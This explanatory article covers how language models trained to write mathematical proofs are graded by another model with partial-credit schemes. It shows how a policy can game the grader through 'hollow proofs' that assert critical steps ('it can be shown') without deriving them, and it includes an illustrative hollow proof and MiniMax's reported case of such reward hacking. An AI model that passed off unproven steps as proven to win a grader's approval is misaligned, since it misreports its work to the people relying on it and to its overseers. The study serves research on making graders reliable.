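# Gaming of partial-credit grading for model-written mathematical proofs

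## How are model-written proofs graded, and how does the grade become a training reward?

Gaming of partial-credit grading can occur when developers train a language model to write mathematical proofs. The model writes a proof, a second model awards it points, and the training procedure makes text like the high-scoring proofs more likely. The marking scheme usually gives points for partial progress as well as for a finished proof, so a model could learn to collect points without proving the theorem. Whether it does depends on how the proofs are scored and how the training procedure uses the scores.

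The model in training is called the policy, and the model that reads and scores its proofs is the grader. Papers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or a generative reward model.

### Why a proof needs a grader

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces attempts at a problem. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely. For most mathematical training, the reward is easy to compute because the problem has a known answer, which a short program compares with the answer at the end of the model's text.

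Proof problems often have no final answer to check. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that, for any fixed positive integers k and d, the digits of n^k in base 2n are all greater than d for every sufficiently large odd n. The question already states the conclusion, so a grader has only the argument to assess. Other problems ask for a value as well as a proof, but a correct value is weak evidence that the proof is valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel, and that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs.

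Human experts can judge an argument, but not fast enough for training. For their two main datasets, Ma and colleagues had a team of five experts score 899 proofs. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of four billion parameters to write olympiad proofs. Each batch held 64 problems with 16 proofs per problem, so 1,024 proofs had to be graded before the next batch, more than the five experts scored for both datasets. Shao and colleagues add that annotation takes longer as problems get harder and errors get subtler, so human grading slows down as the policy improves.

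Qu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the grader, partly because it was fast and a slow grader holds up the whole training run. The grader receives the problem, the marking scheme and the proof. It returns a written assessment, a list of errors and a whole number from 0 to 7, which is the only part used in the reward.

### The 0 to 7 scale and the marking scheme

The grading scale comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar competitions, where each problem is worth seven points. Ma and colleagues found that scores fall naturally into four bands: 0 for an incorrect attempt, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof, and 7 for a fully correct one. Partial credit means any score above 0 and below 7.

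A marking scheme (many papers say "rubric") is a set of written rules for how many points each part of a proof earns. In Ma and colleagues' ProofBench dataset, each problem has its own scheme with three parts. Checkpoints are intermediate results that earn points. Zero-credit items are remarks that look relevant but earn nothing, such as a conjecture without proof. Deductions take off one or two points for a particular mistake, or cap the total at some value.

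The scheme for another problem from the 2025 USA olympiad illustrates these parts. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some fixed k smaller than n, every polynomial a_k x^k + … + a_1 x + a_0 that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that such a P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution assumes, for contradiction, that all roots are real. It first reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1. Leaving out one root at a time then gives n polynomials of degree n − 1, each with at least one zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients cannot be zero, which leaves n − 2 possible positions, so two of the n polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same position. It follows that the polynomial left after removing both roots has two neighbouring zero coefficients. This contradicts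 a lemma that no such polynomial has all its roots real and distinct.

The scheme gives one point for the reduction and two points each for the shared position, the neighbouring zeros and the lemma. An incomplete proof of the lemma earns one point. The scheme gives no points for working through specific examples or for stating theorems without using them. The total cannot exceed 6 if the reduction lacks a justification, 5 if the lemma is flawed, or 3 if the proof stops after the shared position.

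Suppose a proof is correct except for the lemma, whose argument is only partly sound. The checkpoints add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, but the cap for a flawed lemma lowers the score to 5.

### Who writes the schemes, and what experts check

Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro to draft the marking schemes from each problem and its reference solutions. The drafting instructions follow published guidance by Evan Chen, whose marking schemes for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad are among the few that are public. Under these instructions, at least four of the seven points go to the main idea and the critical steps, where the difficulty lies, and at most three go to routine work. If a problem has several solutions, the scheme lists a chain of checkpoints for each, and a proof is scored only on the chain that earns it the most points. If a proof contains several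 mistakes, only the largest deduction applies.

Two experts rated trial grading schemes from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's own). In the first round, they compared drafts by Gemini-2.5-Pro and OpenAI's o3 on 18 problems and preferred Gemini's. In the second, they compared two versions of the instructions on 36 problems, and both experts gave a 2 or a 3 to 35 of the 36 schemes included in the quality count. Ma and colleagues report that experts judged roughly 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and of high quality.

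In their comments, the complaint they ranked as most serious was that many drafts awarded points for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, without proof or any demonstration of why it mattered. They also noted that the drafts tied partial credit to the steps of the official solution, whereas a human-written scheme might reward the strength of the result. On one problem, Chen's scheme gave points according to how strong a bound the contestant had justified, while the model's scheme gave points for steps in the official solution.

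Adding checkpoint points up to a total of seven differs from some competition practice. One human-written scheme in the drafting instructions offers 1, 1 and 2 points for attempts that miss the main difficulty, and these points are not added together.

The experts then scored 435 proofs, written by three models (o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1) for 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025. They used the scheme as a reference rather than a checklist, so a valid proof by an unexpected method could still earn full marks. Two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of those cases. When they differed by more, they discussed the proof until they agreed at least on the band. The experts could also consult an AI-written judgement while grading, so their scores may not be entirely independent of it. Researchers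 nevertheless measure graders against these scores, and the best grader in the study differed from them by 0.93 points on average.

QED-Nano extended this method to training. Qu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write grading schemes in the same three-part form for about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. They instructed the grader to credit an intermediate claim only if the proof adequately justifies it.

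### One training step

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. This method, called group-relative training here, evaluates each proof relative to others that the same policy wrote for the same problem.

A step begins with one problem, for which the policy writes G different proofs. The grader scores each of them. The software then turns the score into a reward R: in Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, a public version of the QED-Nano grading set-up, it removes the model's preliminary reasoning before grading and divides the grade by 7, so that R runs from 0 to 1. Optional penalties for length can lower the reward further. Next comes the advantage, which *Part I* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, writes as

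A = (R − m) / s

Here R is the reward of one proof, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of the G proofs in the group. A proof that scores above the group mean has a positive advantage, and the update makes the policy more likely to write such text. A negative advantage makes it less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the group mean estimates what the policy normally achieves on this problem. The policy therefore gains nothing from an easy problem on which every attempt scores well.

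Suppose six proofs in a group receive grades of 0, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 7. The mean is 3. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 4, 4, 0, 9 and 16, which average to 7, so the standard deviation is √7, or about 2.65. The complete proof gets an advantage of (7 − 3) / 2.65 = 1.51, and the empty attempt gets −1.13. The proof with 3 points gets an advantage of 0, so it is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Using R = grade / 7 gives the same advantages, because the factor of 7 cancels. Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which multiplies all six advantages by about 0.91 and keeps their order the same, as *SEAL* (2026) notes for the general case.

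The formula assigns a single advantage to the whole text, so every word of the 6-point proof gets the same +1.13, including the words of the step that lost a point. The training signal doesn't include which checkpoints the proof earned.

A uniformly generous grader does not distort training. If it adds one point to every proof in the group, the mean also rises by one point, so each proof's difference from the mean stays the same (as long as no score reaches the ceiling of 7). Grading errors affect training when they raise some proofs of a problem relative to others. Qu and colleagues therefore chose their grader by comparing how far each candidate placed a proof above or below the average for its problem, ignoring constant shifts.

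### Why developers want partial credit

The simplest reward for a proof would be 1 if it is complete and 0 if it is not. But on a hard problem, all the proofs in a group may be incomplete. Every reward then equals the group mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.) The policy also learns nothing when every proof is complete, but that matters less.

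When all G attempts in a group fail, the policy gets no learning signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calculates the probability of this as (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. A policy that completes a proof once in a hundred attempts will produce no complete proof in 85% of its groups of 16. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same absence of a learning signal under four common training methods, so switching between them does not help.

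Partial credit lets the policy learn from failed proofs. Suppose six attempts at a hard problem all fail to prove the theorem but score 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 and +2, and training moves the policy towards whatever distinguished the 3-point attempt. Qu and colleagues say they use marking schemes because these give dense feedback where plain success signals would be sparse.

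Measurements from other kinds of mathematical training suggest that the loss of signal is large. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples in groups where all rewards were equal rose from about 40% to 69% during training on right-or-wrong answers. Part of this increase came from the model improving and getting more groups entirely right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 70% of training steps produced no gradient in its hardest run on mathematical problems, and recommends a graded reward to fix this. Neither measurement comes from proof training, where the share could be higher or lower.

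Developers can also reduce the need for partial credit by choosing which problems to train on. Qu and colleagues removed problems that their starting model never solved and found that, with 16 proofs per problem, only 2 to 3% of the remaining problems had no successful attempt. That leaves few problems where partial credit is needed. But the filter removes the hardest problems, which developers would most like the policy to learn from.

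Pass/fail grading has a second problem, which arises even when some attempts succeed. It gives a nearly finished proof the same score as a blank page. In a conference poster, Ma and colleagues show a proof from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that experts gave 6 of 7 points and a pass/fail grader rejected. They also had graders pick the best of 16 proofs. Human experts gave the pass/fail grader's picks an average of 2.48 points, compared with 4.14 for the picks of the best 0 to 7 grader and 4.62 for a perfect choice. The better grader also had a reference solution, a marking scheme and five runs to combine, so the scoring scale may not explain the whole difference. The test also measured only selection; Ma and colleagues had not trained a policy with their grader.

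### Coarser scales

Several grading schemes fall between pass/fail and eight possible scores. Shao and colleagues use three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. The levels are the same for every problem, with no list of checkpoints.

The table shows each proof's advantage under the three scales for the earlier group, with grades 0, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 7. These values assume that only a 7 passes, and that on the three-level scale the 6-point proof earns 0.5 and the lower-graded proofs earn 0.

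| Grade out of 7 | Advantage, 0 to 7 scale | Advantage, three levels | Advantage, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.13 | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| 1 (two proofs) | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| 6 | +1.13 | +0.65 | −0.45 |
| 7 | +1.51 | +1.96 | +2.24 |

A three-level scale gives partial credit to a nearly complete proof, which pass/fail grading discourages along with the worthless ones. It doesn't help with the hard problem in the earlier example. The best attempt there earned 3 points on the 0 to 7 scale, which also gives credit for a good start, but it still had a critical gap. On the three-level scale, all six proofs would therefore score 0, and the model would again learn nothing from the group.

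Other developers use only the top and bottom of the competition scale. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a grader that labels olympiad proofs correct (7 points), almost (6), partial (1) or incorrect (0). Hugging Face offers a grading prompt limited to the same four values, and a separate setting that turns every score from 1 to 5 into a 1. With that setting, the hard group would score 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Proofs with some progress would still score higher than those with none, but the 3-point proof would score the same as the 1-point proofs.

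### When the score is wrong

A grader can give a high score to a wrong or incomplete proof (a false positive) or a low score to a correct one (a false negative). In group-relative training, either error also affects how the other proofs in the group are rewarded, because it shifts the average their scores are compared with.

If the grader mistakenly gives 7 to one of the 1-point proofs for the earlier hard problem, where the scores were 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the mean rises from 1 to 2. The overrated proof gets an advantage of +2.04, and the advantage of the 3-point proof, which made the most progress, falls from +2 to +0.41. In the group with scores 0, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 7, a false negative that gives the complete proof 0 lowers its advantage from +1.51 to −0.87. The update then makes the one correct proof less likely and the 3-point proof, whose advantage had been zero, more likely.

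Occasional errors of either kind add noise. An error is more serious when it recurs whenever a proof has some feature the policy can reproduce, because proofs with that feature keep scoring above the average and the policy writes more of them. One example is the hollow proof, which reads like a proof but omits a critical step or asserts it without justification.

Reward hacking is a rise in the training score that comes from exploiting the scoring rather than from better work. The term does not imply that the model intends to cheat, since the update reinforces whatever scored above the average, regardless of the reason. The training score alone cannot reveal reward hacking, because it rises both when a policy proves more theorems and when it has found a weakness in the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by scoring the same outputs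 again with a panel of judge models from different families. An expert or model that does this second scoring, and whose scores never served as the training reward, is called an independent grader.

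## Why can partial credit reward a proof that skips its hardest step?

A marking scheme lists the main ideas of a proof, and a text can name an idea without carrying it out. If the grader gives points for naming the idea, a proof earns credit for work it leaves out. This can happen with the classical theorem that every prime number p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For example, 13 = 2² + 3² and 29 = 2² + 5². The marking scheme, scores and probabilities used with this theorem are illustrations, not measurements.

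### A real proof and a hollow one

The proof has three steps, and a seven-point scheme could reward them as follows.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Find a whole number x such that x² + 1 is divisible by p | 2 |
| Use the pigeonhole principle to find a and b such that a² + b² is positive, divisible by p and below 2p | 4 |
| Conclude that a² + b² = p | 1 |

The second step is the critical one and is worth four points, the minimum that Ma and colleagues reserve for the main idea and critical steps.

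The first step uses Wilson's theorem, the standard result that the product of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by p. Each number in the upper half of that product has the form p − k, so it has the same remainder as −k. Because p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the upper half contains an even number of factors, so the minus signs cancel. The whole product therefore has the same remainder as the square of the product of the lower half, so the product of the lower half is the required x. For p = 13, x = 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 = 720, which leaves remainder 5, and 5² + 1 = 26 is divisible by 13.

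For the second step, let k be the largest whole number below √p, and take all pairs (u, v) of whole numbers from 0 to k. There are (k + 1)² such pairs, more than p, but only p possible remainders on division by p, so u − xv must leave the same remainder for two different pairs. Subtracting one pair from the other gives two numbers a and b, not both zero and each smaller in size than √p, for which a − xb is divisible by p. Then a², x²b² and −b² all have the same remainder, so p divides a² + b². Since a² and b² are each below p, their sum is below 2p. For p = 13, there are 16 pairs and 13 remainders. The pairs (0, 0) and (2, 3) share a remainder, which gives a = 2 and b = 3.

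The last step is short. The only multiple of p between 0 and 2p is p itself, so a² + b² = p.

A hollow proof could derive x correctly and then continue: "By the pigeonhole principle, it can be shown that there are integers a and b, not both zero, such that a² + b² is divisible by p and less than 2p. Hence a² + b² = p." This omits the pairs, the count and the remainders that the pigeonhole argument needs. But every sentence is true, so a grader that looks for false statements will find none.

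A grader that requires the derivation gives this text 2 points, withholding the 4 points for the pigeonhole step and the last point, which depends on that step. A grader that credits named ideas gives it 7. A partial proof that derives x and stops there gets 2 from both graders.

Actual grading instructions can allow a reading between these two. Qu and colleagues told their grader to credit only justified claims, and also to give "conservative partial credit" when a step is plausible but under-justified. Both instructions apply to the pigeonhole sentence, and under the second a grader might add one point and give the hollow proof 3. The phrase "it can be shown" is also realistic. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports it at the hard points of proofs from a training run at the AI company MiniMax.

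### When a bluff pays

Let q be the probability that the grader accepts the asserted step and gives the hollow proof 7 points. Otherwise the grader notices the gap and gives 2. The expected score is

7q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 5q

The honest partial proof always scores 2. The hollow proof therefore never does worse, and it does better on average if the grader makes this mistake at all. With q = 0.1, its expected score is 2.5. (The word "bluff" describes the text here and implies no intention to deceive.)

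The policy might attempt the missing derivation instead. If the attempt succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves a 2-point proof, the expected score is 2 + 5s, so the bluff scores better whenever q, the probability that the grader misses the gap, is greater than s. On an easy problem, s is close to 1, and few graders would miss the gap that often. On a hard problem, s might be 0.01, and the bluff scores better even if the grader misses only one such gap in twenty. Attempting the step and bluffing only after a failure scores higher than either, at 2 + 5s + 5(1 − s)q.

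A deduction changes the calculation. Suppose the scheme takes off d points when the grader catches an unsupported claim. The expected score is then 7q + (2 − d)(1 − q), which exceeds 2 only if

q > d / (5 + d)

With a one-point deduction, bluffing raises the expected score if the grader overlooks more than 1/6 of such gaps. With a two-point deduction, the threshold is 2/7. Two points is the largest possible deduction in this example, because the hollow proof has only two honest points. If a proof has no honest points, no deduction is possible, so any chance of misleading the grader makes bluffing worthwhile.

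### Pass/fail grading has the same weakness

Under a pass/fail reward, the honest partial proof scores 0 and the hollow one scores q on average, so the hollow proof is again the better choice. Deducting points can't discourage it unless the developer introduces negative rewards, because a failed proof already gets the lowest score. Partial credit is therefore not the only cause of the problem, since both kinds of reward fail when the grader accepts an assertion in place of an argument.

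If the grader never made this mistake, only a complete proof could earn full marks on either scale, and a policy able to write complete proofs would score highest by writing them. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves a similar result for its own partial-credit reward, which gives credit for each new point of a reference solution that an attempt reaches. The credits add up in such a way that this reward has exactly the same optimal policies as a pass/fail reward.

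However, one rule in that scheme would be risky for proofs. It counts an intermediate point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so an attempt that reaches the goal gets credit for every earlier point. This is sensible when a program can check the goal, as with a numerical answer. But the two-squares problem states the goal in the question, so any attempt can end with it. A grader that accepted the last line without checking that the attempt had proved it would also give credit for the missing pigeonhole step.

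The general idea is older than language-model graders. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn more reward for cleaning them. They also cited Goodhart's law, under which a measure that seems to track success can stop doing so once a system strongly optimises it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues defined a substitute reward as unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They showed that leaving fine distinctions between outcomes out of the substitute usually does not make it unhackable.

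Pass/fail grading ignores fine distinctions, but it removes one opportunity to gain from bluffing past a hard step. The bluff gets no credit unless the grader wrongly accepts the whole proof. On a 0 to 7 scale, a smaller grading error can give it a single point, and the training procedure can turn that point into a strong signal.

### How normalisation enlarges a one-point gap

In group-relative training, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the gap between scores. In a group of four proofs with scores 2, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the top proof has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73. In a group with scores 0, 0, 0 and 7, the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 3.03, so the top proof has the same advantage, 5.25 / 3.03 = 1.73.

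The same holds for any group of G proofs in which one scores higher than the rest, which are tied. If the gap is g points, the top score is g(G − 1)/G above the mean, and the standard deviation is g√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of √(G − 1), which doesn't depend on g. In a group of 16, the size used for QED-Nano, the top proof's advantage is 3.87.

Suppose three honest partial proofs get 2 points each, and the grader gives the hollow proof 3 because the pigeonhole step looks plausible. The update reinforces the hollow proof as strongly as it would reinforce a complete proof among three worthless attempts.

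The training signal also falls mainly on the asserted step. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and here they are +1.73 for the hollow proof and −0.58 for each of the other three. All four texts contain the derivation of x, so the updates to that shared part roughly cancel. The remaining update favours the sentence that asserts the pigeonhole step, which only the hollow proof contains.

The effect is weaker with pass/fail rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) shows that in groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of scaling by a constant when rewards are 0 or 1. When rewards lie on a grid with steps of 1/n, the division can enlarge a single step n-fold in the worst case, and n is 7 on the proof scale. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music. One of their runs with fractional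 rewards diverged after about 850 training steps, but another, with controls on output length, performed as well as the run with 0/1 rewards.

If the grader wrongly gives a hollow proof full marks, partial credit makes no difference to the update, because scores of 2, 2, 2 and 7 give the same advantages as pass/fail scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Partial credit does make a difference if the grader gives the hollow proof only one point too many. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 3 still give it an advantage of +1.73, while a pass/fail grader would fail all four proofs and the policy would learn nothing from them.

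As hollow proofs become more common, honest partial proofs are penalised more heavily. If the grader accepts every hollow proof, a group with three of them scores 2, 7, 7 and 7. Each hollow proof now gets an advantage of only +0.58, but the honest partial proof gets −1.73. Once all four proofs are hollow, every score is 7 and every advantage is 0. A real proof would also score 7, so it would do no better than the hollow ones. If the developer penalises length, a hollow proof would beat a longer real one.

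*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar loss of signal outside mathematical proofs. Its judge could give high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. At one stage of training, for 41.2% of the prompts, all eight responses received full marks, so the score could no longer distinguish between them. Some of those responses may have deserved full marks.

Researchers have also criticised the division for reasons that don't involve bluffing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the division weights questions differently in training depending on how much their scores vary. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the resulting update, and this bound grows as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks.

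One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The top proof in the group 2, 2, 2, 3 would then get an advantage of 0.75, against 5.25 in the group 0, 0, 0, 7. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on open-ended chat tasks with a learned, noisy reward. Without the division, the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 57.01% to 61.18%. On mathematical problems with exact 0/1 rewards, the change had little effect. The remedy does not stop a hollow proof that receives 7 from being rewarded. In a group with three 2-point proofs, it would get an advantage of 3.75, five times that of the 3-point proof in the first group.

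### MiniMax's filter for groups with similar scores

MiniMax kept the division and instead removed groups whose scores lie close together. Chen and colleagues train on a group only if the standard deviation of its scores exceeds a small positive threshold, because when a grader gives nearly identical scores, the ranking within the group is more likely to reflect noise than quality. In *MaxProof*, a blog post about the same work, MiniMax explains the choice as a trade-off in which graded scores give the policy more to learn from than pass/fail scores but also make the grader's instability more harmful.

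The table applies the filter to three groups, with an assumed threshold of 0.5.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Top advantage | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 | 1.73 | Dropped |
| 0, 0, 0, 7 | 3.03 | 1.73 | Kept |
| 2, 2, 2, 7 | 2.17 | 1.73 | Kept |

The filter removes the first group, where the extra point could be a random error or a small reward for an asserted step. It keeps the third group, even if the 7 is a false positive for a hollow proof. The filter uses only the scores, and the scores would be the same if the fourth proof were complete.

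*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain the difference by modeling a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The bias covers errors that recur with particular features of a text, and the paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias during training. A spread filter works against noise, which is the main source of score differences when proofs are equally good, but a strong bias widens the spread. If asserting a pigeonhole step without proving it gains a proof five points, the spread of its group exceeds the filter's threshold.

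Even a small bias can pass the filter if the group also contains a poor attempt. Scores of 0, 2, 2 and 3 have a standard deviation of 1.09, so the filter keeps the group. If the hollow proof received the 3, its advantage is 1.15, while the two honest partial proofs get 0.23 each.

The filter can also discard progress that partial credit was meant to reward. It drops the group 2, 2, 2, 3, even though the last proof might have made real progress, for example by setting up the pairs and counting them.

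### How accurate partial credit can slow learning

Partial credit can cause problems even when the grader makes no mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues analysed which outputs gain probability during training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In the simplest version of their model, the training pressure on an output is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. A common output with a mediocre reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rare output with an excellent one.

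For example, suppose a policy writes a complete 7-point proof in 1% of attempts, a 2-point proof in 20%, and text that scores 0 in the rest. Its average score is 0.47. The pressure towards complete proofs is 0.01 × (7 − 0.47) = 0.065. The pressure towards 2-point proofs is 0.20 × (2 − 0.47) = 0.306, nearly five times as much. If only complete proofs earned points, the pressure towards them would be about the same, but 2-point proofs would become slightly less common.

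Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a simplified policy and exact averages over all possible outputs. Actual training uses small samples, so a policy with a 1% success rate would usually get no signal from pass/fail rewards. Pass/fail therefore has a smaller advantage in practice than in this calculation.

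Shang and colleagues also tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. They also found cases in which partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

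Shang and colleagues show that attraction to a mediocre output need not block progress toward the best one when the two share features. An honest 2-point proof of the two-squares theorem is the beginning of a complete proof, so making it more likely could help. The hollow proof begins the same way but has an assertion where the derivation should be, so making it more likely could make the derivation less likely. Applying the result to proofs is an inference that the experiment did not test.

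According to the same analysis, a wrong reward has little effect if the policy almost never produces the output that receives it. Hollow steps are unlikely to be that rare. The human evaluator for Qu and colleagues found that their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, often wrote circular arguments and unjustified simplifications, and linked these faults to the model's earlier training on final answers.

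### Experiments that compare graded and pass/fail rewards

No published experiment appears to have trained the same proof-writing model on partial-credit and on pass/fail scores from a language-model grader and compared the proofs. Evidence from related tasks is mixed.

The closest comparison comes from formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which software checks every step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compares rewarding finished proofs, individual proof commands (called tactics), and both. Rewarding both worked best. With rewards for tactics alone, the policy settled too early, which the paper attributes to the lack of an overall objective. This supports adding partial credit to a reward for the finished proof. But Lean checks the partial results, so a step asserted without proof can't earn points there the way it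 can with a language-model grader.

In short-answer mathematics, *APTER* (2026) kept the training method fixed and replaced a right-or-wrong reward with a question-specific marking scheme. The score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 37.75 to 41.63, and the other two mathematical benchmarks also improved. Answers on this examination are numbers, so the gain doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of the argument, but it also doesn't show whether the model's arguments became more complete.

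*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared three rewards for reasoning in several subjects: a right-or-wrong mark, a single overall rating, and a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. Right-or-wrong rewards left many groups without a useful signal, and overall ratings were noisy. The list of criteria gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions, once with a reward for exact answers and once with a reward for the share of words that matched the reference answer. Average scores over five benchmarks were almost the same, at 48.0 with the exact reward and 48.2 with the partial one. The partial reward raised the score from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, a set of factual questions, but lowered results on GSM8K and FinQA, where answers are often numbers and a single wrong digit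 or sign can make a mostly matching answer wrong.

A hollow proof is a similar near miss, since most of its text can match a correct proof while the critical step is missing. But the word-matching reward was a fixed formula, whereas a grader that reads the argument can in principle notice the gap. None of these experiments measured how often a language-model grader notices it. That probability, q, determines whether bluffing raises the expected score.

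## Has this happened in real training runs?

This has happened at least once. While developing its M2 series of models, MiniMax trained a policy to write proofs, using a single grader with a marking scheme. The training metrics looked healthy for the first several hundred iterations. When Chen and colleagues examined the proofs more closely, they found that the policy had learned to write in ways the grader overrated.

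Qu and colleagues trained a small model, QED-Nano, with a similar kind of reward and found no clear sign of hacking. But the two teams checked for hacking in different ways, so the runs are hard to compare.

### How MiniMax's proofs changed

The visible text of the proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to about 10,000, and the hidden reasoning before it grew even faster. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer proofs earn higher marks because they are more likely to contain the marking scheme's keywords and because their gaps are harder to spot. Length alone is weak evidence of gaming, though, since a proof that fills in its missing steps also gets longer. Qu and colleagues also saw outputs lengthen in one of their runs.

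The proofs also became more alike. Most came to have numbered "Step" headings, a "Verification" section and a "Final Answer" block, even where these made no sense for the problem. The paper gives the share of such proofs as more than 80% in one place and 70 to 80% in another, and the company's blog post gives the lower range. In that post, Chen and colleagues report that about 80% of proofs at first opened with "To prove" or "To solve" and about 10% with "We are given". By the end, 90% opened with "We are given" and 10% with "To prove" or "To solve".

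A heading or an opening phrase doesn't make a proof wrong. The change shows that training altered the policy's style, which MiniMax attributes to the grader's preferences. Having the grader score the same proof with each opening would test that explanation directly.

The most damaging change was that the policy began to write "it can be shown" or "after simplification" in place of the difficult part of the argument, which made the text a hollow proof. In the paper, Chen and colleagues say the grader rarely caught these phrases because the surrounding text was correct and contained the expected keywords. The blog post makes the weaker claim that such proofs sometimes scored too high. Neither source reports how often the grader accepted these phrases, which would have given an estimate of q, the probability that a grader accepts an asserted step.

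The last pattern they list is adaptation to the phrasings and formats that one grader rewarded and the errors it tended not to penalize. This pattern overlaps with the other three and is hard to demonstrate from any single proof. The evidence for it is the gap between the training grader's scores and a second grader's.

### How many proofs the grader overrated

MiniMax measured that gap by rescoring proofs with an independent grader, which it does not identify. In the blog post, Chen and colleagues count a proof as a false positive if the training grader gave it at least 0.7 out of 1 and the independent grader gave it at most 0.3. On a seven-point scale, these limits are roughly 5 and 2 points. The share of false positives rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training.

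This is a share of all proofs, including those with low training scores, so it can rise even if the grader is no easier to fool. Suppose 20% of proofs get high training scores at the start and 14.5% of those are badly overrated, which is 2.9% of all proofs. If the policy improves until 55% of its proofs get high scores, and 14.5% of those are still badly overrated, the share rises to 8.0%. Ruling this out would require the number of proofs with high training scores at each stage, which MiniMax's written account does not include.

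The definition also excludes moderate grading errors. A proof that gets 1.0 from the training grader and 0.5 from the independent one does not count as a false positive, even though it may lack a critical step. The share of overrated proofs could therefore be well above 8%.

### The audit of 30 top-scoring proofs

An appendix to the paper reports a closer check of 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250 of the run. The training grader had given them full or nearly full marks, with an average of 0.99. A second grader judged 5 of them correct (17%), 15 partly correct (50%) and 10 incorrect (33%), with an average score of 0.55.

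Chen and colleagues call this second grader an "independent expert judge" but do not say whether it was a person or a model. Their wording suggests a language model, since they write that they "prompted" it with the problem, the reference solution and the marking scheme, and condensed its "structured response".

The audit covers only one stage of the run, so it cannot show whether the grader's top scores became less reliable over time. Low accuracy among top-scoring proofs can also occur without gaming if the problems are hard. Suppose a policy proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 2% of all attempts are correct and accepted, and 0.98 × 5% = 4.9% are wrong and accepted, so only 2 / 6.9, or 29%, of the accepted proofs are correct.

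The appendix includes excerpts from four of the proofs, with the second grader's verdicts. All four received full marks in training and 0.1 or less from the second grader. The excerpts show serious gaps in the proofs, but also mathematical mistakes by the second grader.

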